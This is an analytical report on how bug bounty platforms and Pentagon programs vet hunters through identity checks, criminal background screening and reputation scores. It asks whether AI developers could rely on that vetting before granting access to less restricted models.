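HackerOne and Bugcrowd list the reasons for rejection but don't give the share of honest hunters who fail. Singal (2026), in *Inside DHS's RIVR*, described US government tests of identity-check technology that use genuine and counterfeit documents, smartphone images and independent measurement of errors. An AI developer that wanted to rely on a platform's check would need similar measurements for the platform's identity-check vendor and for the countries where the hunters live.

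A hunter whose identity document Veriff does not support cannot pass the check by trying again. HackerOne does not review such documents by hand and makes no exceptions, so the hunter, regardless of skill or conduct, can neither report to paid programs nor receive rewards until Veriff supports the document. If developers relied on the same check, the hunter would lose access to the model for the same reason.

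Pseudonymous hunters can no longer keep their legal name from the platform by turning down bounties, unless they work only on vulnerability disclosure programs (VDPs). They can still appear under a handle, and HackerOne gives verified hunters a forwarding address that hides their real email from clients.

### The cost in privacy

To pay a bug hunter, HackerOne may collect their name, home address, nationality, tax number, identity document and photograph. Together, these would be useful to a thief and to anyone who wanted to find the person who exposed a flaw in their system.

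*Lawmakers warn ID verification companies to bolster security after September hack* (Smalley, 2026) reports that intruders stole customer data from the identity verification company IDScan in September 2026, and that scans of more than 150 million people's identity documents later appeared for sale. IDScan is not one of the vendors that HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Intigriti names, but the breach shows the risk a hunter takes each time another company receives a copy of their passport.

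A platform can reduce the identity data it stores. Bugbop, a small bug bounty platform, explains in *Identity Verification* that documents and selfies stay with the payment company Stripe. Bugbop keeps only two one-way codes, one computed from the document number and the other from the name and date of birth. If the same person verifies a second account, the codes match. Bugbop can therefore detect duplicate accounts, which is the main purpose of the submission checks at Bugcrowd and HackerOne, without holding anyone's passport. Stripe still holds the documents, so this reduces the risk but doesn't remove it.

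### Uber's payment to two intruders

In the autumn of 2016, two men broke into Uber's cloud storage and downloaded records on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's license numbers. They emailed Uber and demanded money. That December, Uber paid them $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty program on HackerOne. The men signed nondisclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

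The payout check should have identified them. Mickos told Reuters in December 2017 that HackerOne always received a W-9 or W-8BEN before paying an award. Yet according to the US Department of Justice, Uber paid the men even though they had refused to give their true names. Both accounts can be correct if nobody checked the name on the tax form against an identity document. Reuters also reported that Uber had made the payment partly to find out who they were.

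Uber identified both men in January 2017 and had them sign the agreements again under their real names, but did not report them to the police. The public learned of the breach that November. Both men later pleaded guilty, and in 2022 a jury convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, of obstructing a federal investigation and concealing a felony. Prosecutors said the two men broke into other technology companies after the cover-up.

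A check like today's would have made a false name much harder to use, and HackerOne would probably have known who the men were before any money moved. But no check at submission or payout could have prevented the theft, because the intruders had already committed it by then and did not need a HackerOne account to do so.

Better identification also would not have corrected Uber's decision to treat extortion as a bounty, because a name deters misconduct only if whoever holds it is willing to act on it. Mickos told the Senate in written answers that extortion has no place in bug bounty programs and that HackerOne advises clients to go to the police. In the same answers, he left it to the client to decide whether a hacker's conduct was authorized. A client with something to hide can therefore approve a payment that it should have reported, so an AI developer cannot take even a large bounty paid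 to a named person as proof that the person behaved properly.

### Would reusing the result save anything?

Anthropic's identity check is much like those on bug bounty platforms. Like OpenAI, Anthropic uses Persona, and the check typically takes less than five minutes, according to Claude Help Center's *Identity verification on Claude*.

| | HackerOne | Bugcrowd | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Veriff | Jumio | Persona |
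| Document | Physical original | Photograph or uploaded file | Physical original |
| Selfie | If requested | Always, by webcam | If requested |
| Repeat checks | Every 12 months, or sooner on request | None planned | Prompts can appear during routine checks |

If Anthropic accepted a platform's identity check result, it would save the vendor's fee for one check, and the hunter would save about five minutes. The privacy benefit would be larger, because a hunter who works through HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Intigriti and also applies for a less restricted model may end up showing a passport to Veriff, Jumio, Onfido and Persona.

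Anthropic's and Bugcrowd's identity checks are not equivalent. Anthropic refuses scans, while Bugcrowd accepts an uploaded file. A Bugcrowd check may also be years old if the hunter first verified their identity to receive a payment. A developer could ask the platform for the date and method of each check.

A harder problem is that a platform's identity check is tied to an account. To use the result at Anthropic, a hunter would presumably log in to HackerOne and authorize the transfer, but anyone who had bought or stolen the account could do the same. Asking for a new document and selfie would expose many of these impostors, so the developer has a good reason to keep its own five-minute check.

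Unlike Persona, bug bounty platforms know which legal name belongs to which handle. The hunter in the previous section had six years of reports under a handle and no easy way to connect them to a passport. HackerOne already has that connection, because the name on the tax form must match the verified identity. With the hunter's consent, it could tell Anthropic whether the profile owner's name and date of birth match the applicant's. A yes or no would be enough, and no one would have to send another copy of the passport.

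## Criminal background checks and government programs

Once a platform has linked an account to a legal name, it can hire a screening company to search for that person's criminal convictions. HackerOne and Bugcrowd arrange this for a small group of hunters who have already proved themselves through their reports, and clients with sensitive systems can limit a program to that group. The practice developed alongside US government bug bounties. HackerOne says its scheme, Clear, began in 2016, the year it ran the Pentagon's first bounty.

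### How a hunter joins Clear

Clients buy Clear as an add-on for a private program. To be eligible for the background check, according to HackerOne's *Background Checks*, hunters must be at least 18, have passed the identity check and have accepted Rules of Engagement with stricter confidentiality terms than the ordinary contract. They must also have earned at least $15,000 in bounties and have a Signal score of at least 4, which reflects how reliably their reports are valid, and an Impact score of at least 15, which reflects how serious those reports are. A client can also propose a hunter who isn't in Clear, and HackerOne then invites that person to complete the checks.

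Checkr runs HackerOne's background checks. Hunters give it their full name, date of birth and contact details, and Americans add their Social Security number. Once Checkr has every form it needs, a result takes four or five days on average in the United States and up to 16 in the Netherlands. HackerOne repeats the check "regularly" and withdraws Clear status from anyone who doesn't renew it. An older version of HackerOne's *Advanced Vetting* names Sterling Talent Solutions as the screening company.

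For hunters based in the United States, the check has several parts:

| Search | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Social Security number trace | Past addresses and other names the person has used |
| Local, state and federal criminal records | Felonies and misdemeanors; the state search covers 46 states and Puerto Rico |
| Nationwide databases | Places where the person may have lived, worked, studied or committed a crime |
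| Sex offender registry | 49 states |
| US Treasury watchlist | People the Treasury has listed as potential threats to national security |

The background check starts with an address trace because many American criminal records are kept locally, and the searcher uses old addresses to decide where to look. A conviction in a county where the bug bounty hunter never lived is therefore easier to miss.

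Elsewhere, Checkr performs the fullest search that local law allows. HackerOne's undated data sheet, *Crowdsourced Security with Background & Identity Checks*, lists local and national criminal searches, validation of a criminal record certificate and a wider sanctions check. The search goes back seven years everywhere.

Hunters who pass the background check get the same blue badge whatever their country. An empty result means less where courts keep incomplete records or the law permits only a narrow search, but clients can't tell this from the badge. HackerOne says the law forbids such checks in Israel, Hong Kong and 13 other places, so hunters there cannot join Clear.

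HackerOne certifies hunters whose background check returns no "red flags", but its guide doesn't list which offenses count as red flags, and Checkr doesn't disclose the reason for a rejection.

### Citizenship, residency and what the client sees

Some clients must also know a hunter's citizenship or residency, for example to meet the terms of a government contract. Veriff, which does HackerOne's identity checks, confirms this in an additional session that accepts only certain documents for each country. HackerOne defines citizenship as formal membership of a country, with the right to its passport, and residency as the legal right to live and work there, but neither shows where the hunter is during a test.

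Clients can require hunters to sign a custom agreement before joining a program, and can then download a list of everyone who signed, with each person's full name, username, country and Clear status. The list contains most of what an AI developer would want from a platform, including the legal name behind each username, which public profiles often don't show.

Bugcrowd's hunters progress from public programs to private ones and then to "restricted engagements", according to the company's *Getting to know the crowd*. Only a highly trusted group is eligible for a background check, and only by invitation. For unusual requirements, Bugcrowd also looks for testers with security clearances, interviews candidates and takes referrals from the client's employees.

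### Hack the Pentagon

The Department of Defense announced the first US federal bug bounty in early March 2016. MilitarySpot's *DoD Invites Vetted Specialists to 'Hack' the Pentagon* (2016) reported that "vetted computer security specialists" would undergo background checks before testing the department's public web pages.

By the end of the month, the department had moved the criminal check from the start of the process to the end. According to *"Hack the Pentagon" Cybersecurity Initiative* (2016), in the US Navy magazine CHIPS, participants had to be "U.S. persons" and must not appear on the Treasury's list of sanctioned people. Only those who submitted a qualifying report would go through a basic criminal screening, which they could refuse if they gave up the bounty. The stated purpose of the screening was to ensure that "taxpayer dollars are spent wisely".

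People with criminal records could hack the Pentagon's websites but probably couldn't collect a bounty. Gizmodo's *The Pentagon's Rewards Program for Hackers Has a Bizarre Loophole* called this strange and unfair. The Pentagon had not said whether any conviction would disqualify a hunter, or only a felony or a computer crime, so hunters with convictions could not tell in advance whether they would be paid.

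The complaint about fairness was sound, but the late check made some sense as a security measure. The five sites in scope were public, and anyone with a criminal record could already reach them. The department kept its critical systems out of the program, so registering gave hunters legal permission to test the sites but very little new access.

The Hack the Pentagon pilot ran from April 18 to May 12. According to the Department of Defense's *"Hack the Pentagon" Fact Sheet* (2016), 1,410 people registered and sent 1,189 reports, of which 138 were valid and unique. Only people whose reports qualified faced a background check, so at most 138 people, fewer than one in ten registrants, could have been checked.

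Payments ranged from $100 to $15,000 and totaled about $75,000, according to HackerOne's *Hack the Pentagon*. The whole pilot cost $150,000, or just under $1,100 per valid flaw. The department estimated that a comparable audit by an outside firm would have cost more than $1 million. Earlier penetration tests had missed the flaws found in the pilot.

HackerOne's part in the vetting is the closest precedent for a platform acting as a broker. *Identifying Security Vulnerabilities in Department of Defense Websites*, by the U.S. Digital Service, a government technology team, gives several reasons why the department used a platform. HackerOne already had the trust of hackers and could quickly subcontract a background check firm. Using the platform also eased a fear among hackers that the military was collecting their personal details for a database. A hunter who wouldn't send a Social Security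 number to the Pentagon might send it to a private company. Some hunters may likewise be more willing to give their details to a platform than to an AI developer, although a developer can't prosecute them.

### Wider eligibility, more sensitive systems

Hack the Army followed in November 2016 and covered sites more important to daily operations, including recruiting sites. Government employees could now take part, though without pay, and 25 registered, 17 of them military personnel.

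In Hack the Army's best finding, a researcher started at the public recruiting site goarmy.com, passed through a badly configured proxy and reached an internal Defense Department site that normally requires special credentials, according to HackerOne's *Hack The Army Results Are In*. Neither of the two flaws involved was serious alone. The researcher entered the internal network without realizing it and reported the flaws. If the same person had wanted to explore that network instead, a screening done only before payment would have come too late.

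In 2017, Hack the Air Force became the first federal bug bounty to admit foreigners. It accepted people from Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which together with the United States form the "Five Eyes" intelligence alliance. Federal News Network's *In DoD first, Air Force launches bug bounty open to foreign hackers* reported that officials wanted a more realistic picture of the threats to military systems but were wary of going beyond those close allies.

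Frank (2017), in *Hack the Air Force results released*, reported that 33 participants came from outside the United States and that the highest earner, who submitted 30 valid reports, was 17. A 17-year-old would be too young for Clear under today's rules.

In December 2021 the Department of Homeland Security launched Hack DHS, which covered selected external systems and paid up to $5,000 per flaw. The department vetted hunters before they took part, according to CyberScoop's *Hackers find 122 vulnerabilities*, even though the systems were on the public internet, like the Pentagon's in 2016. The department planned three phases, and by April 2022 it had drafted a five-year contract worth up to $40 million for a company to run the platform and manage the researchers (Edwards, 2022).

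| Program | Who could join | Participants | Valid reports | Bounties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hack the Pentagon, 2016 | US persons | 1,410 registered | 138 | About $75,000 |
| Hack the Army, 2016 | US only; government staff unpaid | 371 registered | About 118 | About $100,000 |
| Hack the Air Force, 2017 | Five Eyes countries | More than 270 | 207 | More than $130,000 |
| Hack DHS, first phase, 2021–22 | Hunters the agency had vetted | More than 450 | 122 | $125,600 |

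Alongside these publicized contests, the Pentagon let smaller groups into its internal systems. From 2016 it used HackerOne for public websites and Synack's screened hunters for sensitive internal systems, according to U.S. Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon* (2017). In 2018 it gave HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Synack contracts worth $34 million to run programs through 2021, which now also covered private assets, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Spending $34 Million To Expand Ethical Hacking Program*. By the start of Hack the Army 3.0, it had run 14 public bounties and ten private ones on sensitive systems, according to ITPro's *US launches "Hack the Army 3.0" bug bounty program*.

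By October 2022 the number of Pentagon bug bounties had passed 40, according to Defense Digital Service's *Hack the Pentagon & Bug Bounty 101* (2022). Each cost $250,000 to $800,000, compared with $150,000 for the whole 2016 pilot. Possible targets included internal networks, industrial control systems and hardware, and vendors could bring hunters on site when a system couldn't be tested remotely.

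By 2022 the Pentagon had handed the vetting to its vendors. In *Hack the Pentagon For DoD Partners* (2022), Defense Digital Service promised military customers that approved vendors had put the hunters through "an extensive background screening", and it extended eligibility to people from NATO countries. Hunters had to sign up with a vendor such as HackerOne, Bugcrowd or Synack rather than with the department. An AI developer might delegate vetting in nearly the same way, except that the Pentagon still decided which system to expose and could watch it closely.

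The same guide acknowledges that system owners may be nervous about letting hunters test live systems. It still recommends doing so, and argues that the risk is acceptable because the rules are detailed, hunters' activity is logged in detail, and hunters need to protect their professional reputations. It doesn't include the background screening among these reasons. The people with the most experience of these programs apparently relied at least as much on monitoring hunters, and on hunters' concern for their reputations, as on criminal record checks.

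Eligibility didn't keep widening, and in 2023 it varied with the system being tested. In January the Pentagon drafted plans for Hack the Pentagon 3.0, aimed at the systems that control heating, air conditioning and other machinery at its headquarters. The draft called for a private group of "skilled and trusted researchers" that might be limited to US persons, according to Nextgov's *Hackers to get a crack at systems running the Pentagon* (2023). They would work in person, for no more than 72 hours, on unclassified systems only. In December, a one-year bounty on a few public sites started with hunters whom Bugcrowd had invited, but the department planned to open it to the public later, according to *Continuous Bounty* (2023), from the Pentagon's digital and AI office (CDAO).

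### The Pentagon's open door

The Pentagon also opened an unpaid vulnerability disclosure program in November 2016, six months after its first bounty ended, that takes reports from anyone, including people it has never vetted. Its staff publicly credit good work, for example by naming a researcher of the year.

Reports to the VDP rose from about 300 a month to as many as 2,000 in fiscal 2021 before falling back, according to the news site The Record, which said 25,762 reports had required some kind of fix. The four bounties in the table above produced 585 valid reports. The VDP has an advantage in this comparison because it has run for years and isn't confined to a few sites, but the figures show that people whose criminal records nobody had searched did a great deal of useful work. The Cyber Crime Center (DC3), which runs the program, has since processed its 50,000th report.

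For one week in July 2022, the Pentagon ran a trial called Hack U.S. that paid for serious flaws reported within the scope of its vulnerability disclosure program. Nearly 270 people took part and sent 648 reports. The organizers judged 349 of them actionable and paid out $75,000, according to The Record's *Pentagon bug bounty program turns up nearly 350 vulnerabilities*.

The department now calls itself the Department of War. DC3's *Vulnerability Disclosure Program* still invites reports and has a separate channel for defense contractors' systems. Every hunter on HackerOne's paid programs must now pass an identity check, but Clear members must also pass a criminal record search, meet performance thresholds and, for clients who want it, prove their citizenship.

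### Does Clear make hunters better?

HackerOne claims in its data sheet that Clear hunters submit 24 times more high and critical reports than other hunters, and 205 times more valid ones. A client could easily attribute the difference to the vetting.

Most, perhaps all, of the gap must come from how HackerOne picks the members. To join, a hunter needs $15,000 in bounties and high scores for valid, serious reports. The comparison group is everyone else on a platform that advertises a community of a million, including beginners and people who send one bad report and leave. Dividing the two multiples (205 by 24) also implies that a serious report from a Clear hunter is about eight and a half times as likely to be valid, which is close to what the minimum Signal score selects for. Members are then invited to programs that other hunters can't see, which gives them more chances to find serious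 flaws.

The newer figures in HackerOne's *Vetted Cybersecurity Partners* have the same problem. Clear hunters from more than 60 countries have found over 65,099 valid flaws, 44,524 of them high or critical. These numbers are good evidence that Clear contains skilled people, but not of what the criminal record check contributed, because nobody joins by passing that check alone.

A fair test would compare hunters who all meet the performance thresholds, some checked and some not. HackerOne could draw the unchecked group from hunters in Israel and the other places where it cannot run the check. The test would measure the misconduct that background checks are meant to prevent, such as testing out of scope or leaking a client's flaw, whereas HackerOne's advertised figures count only flaws found.

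### What a clean record says about misuse

A passed check means the search found no disqualifying conviction from the past seven years in the records it covered. A crime leads to a conviction only if someone notices and reports it, the police find the culprit, and a court convicts them. Hacking often goes unnoticed or unreported. Uber didn't tell the police about its two intruders, so a criminal record search in early 2017 would not have turned up their theft. An 18-year-old has also had almost no time to acquire an adult record.

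How much the check reduces risk depends on the share of would-be misusers who have a recent conviction that a search can find. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 hunters apply for a less restricted model and ten of them would misuse it. One of those ten has a findable conviction, and so do 30 of the honest applicants. Rejecting all 31 leaves nine misusers among 969 people, which lowers the risk per approved user from 1% to 0.93%. If five of the ten had findable convictions, the risk would fall to about 0.52%, a worthwhile reduction. The first case seems more likely for skilled hunters with a long record of valid reports, because most people with serious criminal convictions are unlikely to have spent years building such a record. This is a guess, but an AI developer could collect data on it by recording which of its banned users had convictions.

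Programs also lose out when background checks reject honest applicants. Some able security people have a criminal past, and Gizmodo suspected that the Pentagon knew this and wanted their help anyway. The seven-year limit reduces this problem, since someone convicted ten years ago can pass. Parts of the search also have little to do with hacking. Being on a sex offender registry may be a good reason to keep someone out of an in-person event, but it is weak evidence of what they would do with an exploit.

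There are better arguments for the check than prediction. It identifies people with recent convictions for computer crime, whom few clients would knowingly invite. It also gives a client something to show an auditor. HackerOne's data sheet lists satisfying "a wary legal department" among the reasons to buy Clear. An AI developer also has auditors and critics, and would be in a stronger position after a misuse scandal if it had run the check.

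Clear could also fill a gap in Anthropic's rules for Red Team Access, which leave background checks to employers. Clear names its screening company, publishes a list of the American records it checks, and repeats the check, so a developer would know more about a Clear hunter's screening than about many employees' screening. Independent hunters can't benefit from this today, because Anthropic doesn't admit individuals to Red Team Access.

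### The 2021 exposure

Background checks create sensitive files. In June 2021, a hunter using the name frozensolid reported to HackerOne's own bounty program that the company's handling of Clear checks had disclosed other hackers' information (*Mishandling of hackerone clear background checks*, 2021). The public summary doesn't specify which details were disclosed or how many people were affected.

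The incident weakens one reason hunters had in 2016 for preferring a platform to the Pentagon, which was that their personal details would be safer with the platform. A background check file can do more damage than a copied passport because it may contain old addresses, former names and a conviction the hunter has never mentioned to clients or colleagues. If platforms began to vouch for hunters to AI developers, the developers would need only the result of the check, its date and the countries whose records Checkr had searched.

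## Private programs and reputation scores

Few hunters take a criminal background check. Clients judge the rest mostly by scores the platform computes from their past reports. Even Clear requires hunters to have minimum scores before the background check begins.

HackerOne introduced its first score, Reputation, in October 2014 to recognize the best hunters and help clients spot good reports, according to HackerOne's *Expanding Reputation*. Platforms now also use scores to decide who gets into private programs. An AI developer would instead want to know whether a high scorer can be trusted with a model that writes exploits.

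### How the platforms keep score

A HackerOne account starts with a Reputation of 100, and the score can't fall below zero. According to HackerOne's *Reputation*, a report changes the score when the client accepts or rejects it, and again if the client pays a bounty.

The points for a bounty depend on what the program usually pays. Suppose its bounties average $1,000, with a standard deviation (a measure of their spread) of $800. A bounty of $1,800 or more earns 50 points, a smaller one above $1,000 earns 25, one between $200 and $1,000 earns 15, and anything less earns 10. A program's first ten bounties earn 10 points each, and HackerOne recalculates those points afterwards. A $2,000 bounty from a program that usually pays little can therefore earn more points than a $5,000 bounty from one that usually pays a lot.

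Reputation is a running total, so a hunter can build a high one by filing many reports. HackerOne therefore also publishes two averages. Signal, which ranges from −10 to 7, is the average number of points a hunter earns per report based on the client's verdict. Impact, which ranges from 0 to 50, is the average number of points per bounty. HackerOne's *Signal & Impact* gives the example of two hunters with a Reputation of 141. One has a Signal of 4.6 and the other 2.09, so the first has the better record of valid reports. HackerOne needs more than three closed reports to calculate Signal, and it leaves out duplicates and "Informative" reports, which are accurate but call for no action.

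If a hunter's reports all end up either resolved (+7) or "Not Applicable" (−5), Signal translates directly into a share of valid reports. Call that share *v*:

Signal = 7*v* − 5(1 − *v*) = 12*v* − 5

A Signal of 0 then means that 42% of the reports were valid, and a Signal of 1 means that 50% were. Clear requires a Signal of 4, which means that 75% were valid.

Bugcrowd rates flaws from P1 (critical) to P5 (not exploitable) and awards points based on the rating, according to its *Earning Cash Rewards*. It measures reliability separately as accuracy, which *How we measure researcher performance* defines as valid reports divided by the total of valid and invalid reports. A real flaw that the client chooses not to fix counts as valid. Reports that are out of scope or can't be reproduced count as invalid, and those marked "Not Applicable" don't affect accuracy.

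Intigriti adds points but never deducts them. Its second measure, the validity ratio, is more lenient than Bugcrowd's accuracy measure because duplicates of valid reports, informative reports and risks the client has accepted count as valid, according to Intigriti's *Leaderboard, reputation and streak*. A third measure, the streak, is the severity of the hunter's most serious finding in the past 90 days.

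| | HackerOne | Bugcrowd | Intigriti |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted report | +7, and 10 to 50 more if the client pays a bounty | 40 (P1), 20, 10, 5 or 0 (P5) | 5 (low), 20, 25, 40 or 50 (exceptional) |
| Duplicate of a valid report | Usually +2; −5 if the original was already public | 10 (P1), 5 (P2), otherwise 0 | A fifth of the original's points |
| Invalid report | −5, or −10 for spam | No points lost; accuracy falls | No points lost; validity ratio falls |
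| Out-of-scope report | 0 or −5, depending on how the client closes it | No points lost; accuracy usually falls | No points lost; validity ratio falls |

Bugcrowd used to publish each hunter's average severity, the mean priority number of their valid reports. It dropped the measure after learning that hunters were leaving smaller flaws unreported to protect their averages, according to its *New Researcher Metrics and Qualification for Private Program Invites*. The replacement, priority percentiles, compares a hunter's number of valid reports at each priority level with other hunters' counts, so reporting a small flaw no longer hurts a hunter's standing.

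### From score to invitation

HackerOne sends most invitations automatically. Each day it checks whether a private program has received its target number of valid reports over the past 30 days, and if not, it invites more hunters. HackerOne's *Invitations* recommends a starting target of five. To be eligible, hunters must have an established reputation, a Signal of at least zero and no violations of the code of conduct. They also need either one valid report or more than 25 points from HackerOne's practice puzzles. Clients can set further conditions, such as a higher Signal or a background check.

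An algorithm then uses eligible hunters' past reports, experience and preferences to estimate which of them are likely to find flaws in that program. A clean conduct record makes a hunter eligible, but HackerOne's description gives no indication that a long record of careful conduct further improves the hunter's chances of being selected.

A higher rank improves a hunter's chances of being invited. HackerOne's 90-day leaderboard multiplies Reputation by the hunter's percentiles for Signal and Impact. HackerOne's *90-Day Leaderboard* gives an example with only four hunters, in which the first has a 40% chance of receiving each invitation and the last has a 10% chance. An older formula, described in HackerOne's *Fair and Transparent Hacker Invitations*, took a weighted average of the hunter's percentiles for Reputation (weight six), Signal (three) and Impact (one), which favored volume more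 heavily.

Bugcrowd publishes thresholds for private program invitations. Its original post on the subject, *We are consistently asked "How Do I Earn Private Program Invitations?"*, listed criteria the company had used since 2015. At least half of a hunter's reports from the past 90 days had to be valid, and their average priority had to fall between 1.0 and 3.99. Bugcrowd also considered recent activity, relevant skills and "trust", which it scored from the hunter's record of staying in scope and keeping programs confidential.

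The current requirements are simpler:

- four reports submitted to Bugcrowd, at any time
- one accepted P1, P2 or P3 report that wasn't a duplicate, at any time
- accuracy above 50% over the past 90 days
- one valid P1, P2 or P3 report in the past 90 days

Bugcrowd no longer lists trust among its criteria, although its staff may send extra invitations to hunters who write good reports and deal professionally with clients. The company also uses a matching system, CrowdMatch AI, which it says draws on a hunter's record of skill and professional behavior.

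Some hunters get into private programs without meeting these thresholds. Clients on both platforms can invite a person directly, and Bugcrowd has "waitlisted" private programs that people can apply to even if they have never hunted on the platform. Being in a private program therefore doesn't prove that a hunter earned a good score first.

### Three hunters

Suppose three hunters open new accounts on each platform, and each hunter builds the same 90-day record on all of them. Mina sends 40 reports, 30 about real but minor flaws and ten invalid. Sofia sends four reports, all about critical flaws. Oscar finds eight high-severity flaws within scope, but he also keeps testing systems that the rules exclude and sends six reports about those.

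For HackerOne, we assume that Mina's bounties all fall in the lowest band, Oscar's in the second highest and Sofia's in the highest. We also assume that clients close Oscar's six out-of-scope reports as Informative.

| | Mina | Sofia | Oscar |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne Reputation | 560 | 328 | 356 |
| HackerOne Signal | 4.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| HackerOne Impact | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| Bugcrowd points | 150 | 160 | 160 |
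| Bugcrowd accuracy | 75% | 100% | 57% |
| Intigriti points | 150 | 160 | 200 |
| Intigriti validity ratio | 75% | 100% | 57% |

All three have good enough scores for private programs on HackerOne. Mina has the highest Reputation, but the leaderboard formula would probably put her last. If she is at the 50th percentile for Signal and the 20th for Impact, the 460 points she gained would give her a result of 46. Sofia gained only 228 points, but her result would be about 206 if she is at the 95th percentile for both.

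Bugcrowd would not invite Mina, because she has no report at P3 or above. The original rule would also have excluded her, by a hundredth of a point, because her average priority is exactly 4.0. Sofia and Oscar meet the current thresholds. Intigriti publishes no cutoff, but Oscar would rank first of the three on its leaderboard, which ranks researchers by points.

Oscar loses no points on Bugcrowd or Intigriti. On HackerOne, the result depends on how the client closes his reports. *From Reviewers' Lens* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a report of a real flaw that a client closed as Informative because the system was out of scope, which does not lower the hunter's scores. HackerOne protects such reports deliberately. In *Reputation, Signal & Impact Calculation Enhancements*, johnk gave hunters' "peace of mind" about Informative reports as one aim of a change to the formulas. If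 clients instead closed all six of Oscar's reports as Not Applicable, he would lose 30 points and his Signal would drop to 1.9. He could still get private invitations, but he would no longer qualify for Clear.

On Bugcrowd, Oscar could send a seventh out-of-scope report and keep his accuracy above 50%. An eighth would lower it to exactly 50% and make him ineligible.

The platforms rely on separate conduct records to stop someone like Oscar. HackerOne excludes anyone with a violation, and Bugcrowd's *Platform Behavior Standards* sets out conduct marks, separate from points, that can add up to a ban. But these records only work if somebody notices what he did. If he had tested 50 forbidden systems and reported nothing, every number in the table would be at least as good.

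An out-of-scope report isn't always a sign of bad conduct. In interviews with 24 hunters for *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits* (Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues, 2023), ten said they had struggled with imprecise scopes, and one hunter admitted to sometimes forgetting to read the whole scope. An out-of-scope report lowers a hunter's accuracy by the same amount whether the hunter read the rules carelessly or ignored them on purpose.

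### GitHub's two tiers

GitHub had run a private VIP program for its best hunters for about eight years when it restructured its bug bounty in July 2026. GitHub's *Next chapter* (2026) made the program permanent, set new entry rules and moved the best rewards into it. A hunter needs to meet only one row of the last column to qualify.

| Severity | Public program | VIP program | Findings needed to qualify |
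|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $250 | $1,000 | 7 |
| Medium | $2,000 | $7,500 | 4 |
| High | $5,000 | $20,000 | 2 |
| Critical | $10,000 | $30,000 or more | 1 |

GitHub's public program previously paid $20,000 to more than $30,000 for a critical flaw, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Cuts Public Bug Bounty Payouts, Moves Top Rewards to VIP Tier* (2026). It now also requires a minimum Signal score. Newcomers can send up to four reports to establish one.

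GitHub wants hunters to earn more by "submitting better" instead of submitting more, but the entry rules only partly fit that aim. Seven low-severity findings, worth $1,750 at public rates, qualify a hunter just as a critical finding worth $10,000 does. Mina would qualify with her seventh low-severity finding. An earlier version of the program had stricter criteria, including earnings of at least $20,000 (GitHub, 2023).

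Other organizations now use scores to limit who can report at all. Node.js, a project that maintains widely used server software, announced a minimum Signal of 1.0 after receiving more than 30 reports in a month, according to its *New HackerOne Signal Requirement for Vulnerability Reports* (2026). The project at first exempted newcomers but ended the exemption in February, so people without a Signal must now contact the security team over Slack. Bugcrowd lets new accounts have only one report awaiting review at a time in its managed bounty programs. It also limits hunters whose accuracy falls below 50% to six reports a week, according to its *Submission Limit*.

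These rules suit the problem they address, too many bad reports. GitHub can reasonably select on the quality of findings alone, because promoting the wrong person loses it some money and some of its engineers' time. But an AI developer that makes the same mistake gives that person a tool for attacking other people.

### What the scores measure

Skill, accuracy, rule-keeping and honesty are different qualities, and the scores cover the first two much better than the others.

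Impact and Bugcrowd's priority percentiles are fair evidence of skill, because a hunter can't keep finding critical flaws by luck. But these scores measure hunters together with their tools. *A Bug Bounty Perspective* (2018) reports a large productivity gap between hunters on one platform and suggests the gap is probably related to differences in knowledge and to the use of automated tools.

HackerOne's Signal, Bugcrowd's accuracy and Intigriti's validity ratio measure how often clients agree with the hunter, and clients may be more lenient with hunters who have good scores. Zheng and colleagues found 259 pairs of closely similar reports with different verdicts among 9,942 public HackerOne reports. The hunter with the higher Reputation got the better verdict in 60% of the pairs and the worse one in 25%. In the rest, the two hunters had equal Reputation.

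The researchers also trained a model to classify reports as valid or invalid based on their text. Among the reports it classified as invalid, clients had accepted 59% of those from high-reputation hunters and 31% of those from low-reputation hunters. The researchers concluded that reviewers are more lenient toward established hunters.

That is plausible, but good hunters should also win more of these comparisons because they are right more often. One of the study's examples pairs a report to Palo Alto Software with a nearly identical one to Kubernetes, but the same weakness can matter on one website and be harmless on another. If leniency explains even part of the difference, a high score helps a hunter keep it, and a low score becomes harder to raise. Nine of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed said reviewers don't take people without a reputation seriously.

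Reputation scores reflect rule-keeping only indirectly, as Oscar's case shows. A score can be excellent whether or not its holder follows the rules, so an AI developer that wanted to know this would have to ask for the conduct record.

None of the formulas measures honesty. A hunter who gets into a customer database, copies it and then reports the flaw receives the same seven points as one who stops at the first record. Uber's $100,000 payment to its two intruders in 2016 would almost certainly have earned them the maximum of 50 bounty points under HackerOne's current rules.

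### The missing evidence on misconduct

No published study seems to have tested whether high-scoring hunters misbehave less. Researchers have mostly used public platform data, which record successful reports. *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors* (Zhao, Grossklags and Chen, 2014) analyzed 16,446 reports by 3,254 hunters on Wooyun, then China's leading disclosure platform. *An Empirical Study Of Web Vulnerability Discovery Ecosystems* (2015) compared Wooyun with HackerOne and looked at how their communities grew, how organizations responded and what they paid.

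*Making Markets for Information Security* (2022) used a much larger set of 124,172 flaws that 14,371 hunters had reported through HackerOne by November 2021. The hunters and clients had published the details of only about 9% of these flaws. More active hunters were more likely to link their profiles to accounts elsewhere, which makes them easier to identify and could make misconduct riskier for them. The study didn't measure misconduct, and outsiders would struggle to measure it because Bugcrowd, for example, treats disciplinary decisions as private.

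Hunters seem to value their reputation scores mainly for the work they bring in. Akgul and colleagues asked 159 hunters to rate the benefits of bug bounties, and reputation came ninth out of ten, ahead only of non-cash rewards such as T-shirts. Money came first and learning second. But the same hunters ranked invitations to private programs fourth among 13 platform features, and five of the interviewees said that reputation helped them get those invitations. Hunters may therefore still behave well to protect their scores, despite rating reputation itself so low.

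### Something to lose

The best argument for trusting a long record is that an attacker would have to give up a lot to build one. To match Sofia, a criminal would have to find four critical flaws and report each one to an owner who can fix it. A record of several years would mean giving away dozens. Honest hunters give up almost nothing extra for the same record, because finding and reporting flaws is already their job, so a long record helps distinguish them from attackers.

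A researcher's record also gives them a reason to keep behaving well. The Pentagon's guide for system owners listed this as one reason to accept live testing.

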